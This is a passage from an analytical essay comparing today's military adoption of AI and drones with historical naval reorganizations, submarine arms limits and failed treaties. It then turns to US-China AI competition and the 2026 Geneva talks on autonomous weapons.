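| Protected budget | Weak; mostly one-time money | Strong while the war lasts | Growing, since Maven is becoming a permanent programme |
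| Promotion path | New specialties on the way | Fast promotion in wartime | Little sign of one |
| New doctrine | A new navy centre will write it | Units revise tactics as they fight | Little sign of it |
| New measure of success | The cost exchange | Points for confirmed hits | Mostly speed |

People who think the American reorganization is real can point out how many parts of the government moved at once. The Senate committee proposed a command more than three months before Hegseth announced one, and the navy opened its centre without waiting for either. By Barry Posen's theory, the American military should have little reason to change because it is not losing a war, yet the fighting in Ukraine was enough to prompt it to reorganize. It reacted faster than the navies of the 1920s, which mostly ignored the U-boat campaign even though they had fought in it.

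Sceptics can answer that announcing a reorganization takes little effort. The Pentagon has reorganized its drone offices almost every year since 2023 while deliveries fell short, and it asked for the money in a form that Congress might not provide. The army made its new command out of an old one, and the Senate's version of the joint command might hand much of the command's work back to the services.

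The evidence currently fits the sceptics better, mostly because of funding. The Pentagon's failure to cut older weapons to pay for drones is weaker evidence for their view, because the US Navy reorganized around aviation without cutting its battleships to build carriers. But Moffett had an annual budget and a law that gave aviators a career path, and the drone command has neither yet, though it could have both within a year. A regular drone budget in the Pentagon's next request, or a commander who had made a career in unmanned systems, would be stronger evidence of reorganization than the creation of the command.

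## What does uneven adoption do to an arms race?

A Chinese officer can learn a good deal about the Pentagon's drone reorganization from congressional documents and the defence press, including how uncertain its funding is. An American officer studying China's armed forces can read their doctrine but will find little about their budgets or careers. Both can estimate roughly how many drones the other side has bought, but neither can easily tell how much those drones would improve its fighting. This matters because rivals in an arms race respond to what they believe about each other.

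### How rivals misread each other

Rivals can track a navy's purchases because ships sit in harbours and parliaments vote on funding. A naval attaché in 1914 could have counted British and German submarines quite accurately without learning whose would matter. Reorganization mostly happens out of sight, in war plans, exercises and promotion boards, so a government has to guess at it and may assume that a rival's force works like its own, or like the one it fears. Early in the First World War, Britain designed its J-class submarines partly in answer to mistaken reports that Germany had boats fast enough to sail with a battle fleet.

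The following illustration uses invented numbers. Two rivals, North and South, each buy 100 of the same system in the same year. Each system adds one unit of strength to a force that hasn't reorganized and three units to one that has. North reorganizes in three years, and South takes eight.

| Years since purchase | Systems each side owns | North's strength | South's strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
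| 3 to 8 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| After 8 | 100 | 300 | 300 |

Anyone who counts systems sees two equal forces throughout, and for five years that is badly wrong.

Suppose South discovers in year 4 that North has become three times as strong. South can't reorganize any faster, so it orders 200 more systems, which raises its strength to 300 and restores the balance. North now sees that South has 300 systems to its own 100. If North assumes that South uses them as well as North would, it estimates South's strength at 900 and places a large order of its own. Both governments have reacted sensibly to what they could see, and they are now in an arms race. South's purchases will also make North's estimate correct in year 8, when South finishes reorganizing and its 300 systems are worth 900 units.

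A combat demonstration can make many countries change at once. If North uses its systems in a small war and wins easily, every observer learns what those systems can do, and changes that might have come decades apart happen together. Something like this has followed the fighting in Ukraine. Three countries set up or announced separate drone forces between 2024 and 2026, including the United States, which is not fighting there.

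The demonstration also shows North that its lead will not last. In year 4, North could expect four more years of superiority. If the shock lets South finish in year 6, North has only two, which gives it a reason to fight soon if it expects to fight South eventually. South may have a reason to act even earlier, in year 2, while the two sides are still equal, because North will be ahead a year later. Political scientists call such periods windows of opportunity.

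Japan in 1941 is the nearest historical example of an early lead contributing to war. Its navy had put its carriers under one command that April, ahead of its rivals, and its staff expected Japan's naval strength to fall from about 70 per cent of America's at the end of 1941 to about 30 per cent in 1944. They expected this decline because of American shipbuilding, and an American oil embargo that summer set the deadline for going to war. Japan's lead in massing carriers helped to make the attack on Pearl Harbor possible, but it was not the main reason for it. The US Navy had reorganized more thoroughly around aviation and did not want to start a war, so an early lead is dangerous mostly when the country that holds it already has a serious quarrel.

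North also has to know that South is behind before it is tempted to attack. If North can't see inside South's forces, its safest assumption is that they are as good as its own. This removes the temptation, but North keeps ordering weapons. Not knowing how far a rival has reorganized therefore probably makes a race more expensive, and makes a deliberate attack less likely than if the government felt sure its rival was weak.

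### What slows a race

A new weapon is seldom an immediate threat because the rival that bought it needs years to reorganize its military around it, so a government has time to study the weapon before copying it. Britain let France do much of the early experimenting with submarines and apparently lost little by waiting. The delay helps a government only if it uses the time, though. South could have waited a year or two without much harm, but not eight years.

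Countermeasures can slow a race too. The natural counter to a battleship was another battleship, which helped the Anglo-German competition last sixteen years. Submarines did little to protect merchant ships from other submarines, so Britain countered the U-boats mainly with convoys and escorts. When the best counter to a weapon isn't more of the same weapon, rivals have less reason to match each other's numbers, although they may still spend heavily. In Ukraine, jamming led to drones controlled through fibre-optic cables and drones guided by AI, and nets strung over roads can stop some of both kinds.

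Going first is also expensive, as Britain found with its early carriers. AI models are easier to replace than ships, but a late buyer still starts with a better model. By then, though, the early buyer's officers will have had more practice. Because practice is hard to copy, starting early to learn makes more sense than racing to buy.

### Attempts to limit submarines

Governments first tried to ban the submarine before most of them owned one. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, Russia proposed that navies give up submarines. Britain and Germany, which had none in service, were willing to agree if the other powers did. France, which had been experimenting with submarines for more than a decade, refused and called them defensive weapons. The United States wanted to keep its freedom of action. Within a year and a half of the conference, Britain had ordered five submarines.

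Britain tried again at the Washington conference of 1921–22, proposing to abolish submarines. It had lost more merchant ships to them than any other country. But it also had one of the two strongest surface fleets, and France had just accepted a battleship tonnage one-third the size of Britain's. To the French, abolition looked like a way to make a strong navy safer at the expense of weak ones. France asked for the right to build 90,000 tons of submarines, about three times what it had, and the conference set no limit on submarines.

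The United States had similar trouble after 1945 with the Baruch Plan, its proposal to put atomic energy under international control. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to be similarly suspicious of AI proposals that lock in one country's lead.

The five powers at Washington did sign a treaty on how navies could use submarines. It restated the prize rules and made anyone who broke them, even under orders, liable to trial as if for piracy. It also barred the signatories from using submarines against each other's commerce. The treaty never took effect because all five powers had to ratify it and France never did.

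The London Naval Treaty of 1930 went further by limiting submarine tonnage. Britain, the United States and Japan each accepted a ceiling of 52,700 tons, but France and Italy did not. All five signed a rule that a submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats did not count as safe unless the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. The tonnage ceiling expired at the end of 1936, but the rule had no end date. France and Italy had not ratified the treaty, so in November 1936 the five powers restated the rule in a separate protocol, which Germany joined the same month.

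By then Germany had submarines again. It had surrendered all 176 of its U-boats after the armistice of November 1918 (Donaldson, 2024, *Tirpitz, Treaties and Transgressions*), and the peace treaty then forbade it to have any. But many U-boat officers chose to stay in the small navy that remained, so Germany kept some of its submarine experience. The navy also kept a design bureau in the Netherlands, disguised as a private company, and had submarines built secretly in Spain and Finland (Sagerholm, *The Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*). When Britain agreed to a new German fleet in June 1935, Germany was ready to build, and its shipyards finished 35 of the first 36 boats by the end of 1936.

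The Anglo-German agreement of 1935 limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of British tonnage and its submarines to 45 per cent of Britain's submarine tonnage, though Germany could build up to parity in submarines under certain circumstances. Sagerholm calculates that 45 per cent came to only 24,000 tons. British admirals expected to keep few submarines themselves, so letting Germany have a share of that number seemed harmless. The British government also wanted to avoid a confrontation.

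The agreement limited the submarine fleet by total tonnage, which intensified the dispute between Dönitz and the naval staff over how large the boats should be. They argued for months about how to use the last 11,500 tons, and the navy completed only one boat in 1937. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939.

Limits on numbers therefore did some good for a few years, because governments could check compliance and were at peace. They did not stop Germany from preparing in secret, and they lasted only as long as the governments found them convenient.

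### Why limits on use failed in war

The 1936 rules failed on the first day of Britain's war. On 3 September 1939 the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the liner *Athenia*, killing 118 of the more than 1,100 people on board. Sagerholm explains that the ship was blacked out and zigzagging at high speed, and that the submarine's captain mistook it for an armed merchant cruiser. German captains had orders to follow the prize rules, so the attack was probably a mistake, but Britain took it as the start of an unrestricted campaign, which did begin within a year.

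A submarine usually had to surface to obey the protocol, and on the surface even a merchant ship with one gun could sink it. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarine sightings by radio. Germany could argue that ships that did this had joined the war effort and lost their protection, while Britain could argue that they were only defending themselves. The protocol provided no way to settle the dispute.

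The prize rules also prohibited the use of submarines that was most likely to decide a war. A navy gave up very little by agreeing to them in peacetime, but obeying them in a war against an island nation meant losing its best chance of cutting off the enemy's supplies. The United States had championed the rules at Washington and London, but it abandoned them within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

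Nobody faced much punishment afterwards, because winners can hardly punish losers for breaking a rule that both sides have broken. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Dönitz had broken the protocol, but it did not base his sentence on this. It cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Norway and Denmark, and Admiral Nimitz's statement that American submarines had fought the same way since their first day in the war.

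The rules did affect navies in peacetime. Sagerholm thinks they weakened support in Germany for building submarines, which competed with surface ships for money and materials. They discouraged the US Navy from openly preparing its captains to attack merchant shipping. The protocol restrained preparation more than fighting, and the navies that had prepared least had to learn during the war.

### The American and Chinese competition in AI

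According to Hatz, scholars mostly agree that the competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because the technology has so many civilian uses. They accept that it could include an arms race in military AI. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats such a race as already under way. That is plausible for Russia and Ukraine, which constantly copy and counter each other's drones. The evidence is weaker for the United States and China. Each watches the other, but American officials explained their new drone command mainly by the fighting in Ukraine, so it is hard to say how much less the United States would spend if China spent less.

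The gap between American and Chinese models is small. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The Pentagon allowed itself six months to remove Claude from its systems. The true gap may be wider, because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

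China is much further behind in computing power. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The gap matters for work that needs many copies of a large model running at once, such as sorting intelligence for a whole theatre of war, but less for steering a drone, since guidance software can run on a module that costs under $100.

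Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may partly explain why the gap in models is small. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that one American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies considered it one factor among several. Either way, a lead in models will not protect anyone for long if rivals can copy it this easily.

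A country can use distillation to copy some of a rival model's abilities, but it can't copy a headquarters that knows how to use the model. If China and the United States have similar models, the difference between their armed forces will depend mostly on how well each has reorganized to use them, which is what each finds hardest to see in the other. A Chinese general who knows that American models are three months ahead still doesn't know whether American staffs use them well, and an American general has even less information about Chinese staffs.

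According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argued in July that talks with Beijing about AI safety would help with this by giving Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible reason to talk, although Beijing would learn about American weaknesses too. Hatz also cites work by Jeffrey Ding on American help with nuclear safety in Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust because it exposes sensitive information. Detailed help with the safety of military AI would raise the same problem.

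Hatz's review covers little on whether one state could check another's military AI, but this would clearly be hard. A satellite can photograph a warship, but a drone that needs a person's approval to attack and one that doesn't may be the same aircraft with different software settings, which a crew could change after an inspection. Records of who authorized each strike would be better evidence, but sharing them would give a rival a detailed account of how the military fights. The records also would not show how carefully anyone had considered a strike before authorizing it.

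The US and China have begun to discuss these problems but have not solved them. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

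The Shenzhen understanding is a limit on use, like the prize rules, but it is vaguer. The 1930 rule specified when a lifeboat counted as safe. Under the understanding, an officer is involved in the decision whether they spend 20 seconds or an hour approving a target. The understanding still has some value because it gives people inside both militaries something to cite when a colleague proposes removing the human altogether.

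### The talks in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons have run for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that already restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. In August he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had warned that a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway" (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*).

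The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of the last night. Løvold favours a treaty, but the useful part of the account is the sequence of drafts.

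Supporters first gave up the word "protocol", which would have meant a binding treaty. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

Under the UN conference's final text, a group of government experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. During the conference, Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", while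 the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said people could view the result positively or negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The pessimistic view seems closer to the truth. The two governments that most wanted to avoid restrictions can still block a binding agreement in 2028, and they have given no sign of changing their minds. France's refusals in 1899 and 1922 had much the same effect, because the other naval powers would not give up a weapon that a rival kept.

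Supporters of a treaty could get around the veto, because Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of the parties, currently 65 states, call a negotiating conference without consensus (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaigners, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But being open to negotiation is a weaker commitment than asking for a conference that Russia and the United States oppose.

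A treaty without the main military powers has a precedent. In 1997, after the same convention had failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, governments wrote a separate treaty that most of the world joined. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. The treaty reduced the use and sale of mines, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia. These were the members that most expected to need mines, and they were the first to give up the ban, before any war had reached them.

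### Is it prudent to race?

The best argument for adopting military AI quickly is that reorganization can't be hurried later. Germany gave submarines priority in 1943, and its new boats arrived too late to affect the Atlantic campaign. The US Navy could fight from carriers in 1942 because it had been training aviators since the 1920s. A government that waits for its own war to show that AI is useful may have the money and factories to adopt it but no officers who know how to use it.

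Using a weapon also teaches a force how to defend against it. The Admiralty told Parliament in 1901 that experiments with its first submarines would help it judge their true value. A military that has never tried to fool its own targeting software is unlikely to know how an enemy would. These arguments support early trials and training more strongly than large orders. They also don't depend on winning a race, since a country would want officers who understood the technology even if its rival had bought none of it.

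The case against racing is that people in a hurry accept systems that don't work. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the fears of a nuclear arms race with the rewards of a race for a patent. In the model, spending more on safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner, just as better brakes may encourage a driver to go faster. Closely matched competitors are also especially dangerous in the model, and by late 2026 the best American and Chinese AI models were only months apart.

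Secrecy is unlikely to give the leader in AI more time to make its systems safe. Hatz also cites Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which found that Soviet spies got past even that project's security. Ord concludes that rivals would stay close behind a leading AI developer, leaving it little time to make a powerful system safe at the last moment. His conclusion also applies to militaries that expect to put off testing until they are ahead.

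A model can't show how often any of this will happen, and hurried adoption doesn't always end badly. Britain's hurried ocean convoys of 1917 worked, although if they had failed, Britain would only have lost merchant ships that it was losing anyway. By contrast, the United States took almost two years to fix its untested torpedoes of 1941.

The harm a mistake can do depends heavily on where the software is used. An officer can correct a bad supply schedule, and if software steers a Ukrainian drone into the wrong bush, Ukraine loses a cheap drone in a war that has already begun. But a system that wrongly identifies an attack in the Taiwan Strait could start a war between two nuclear powers, and an opposing system that responds just as quickly would leave little time to find the error. Racing to adopt AI is least defensible for systems like these, even for a government convinced that it must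 adopt AI quickly everywhere else.

Crisis communications are meant for that kind of accident, but they work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers.
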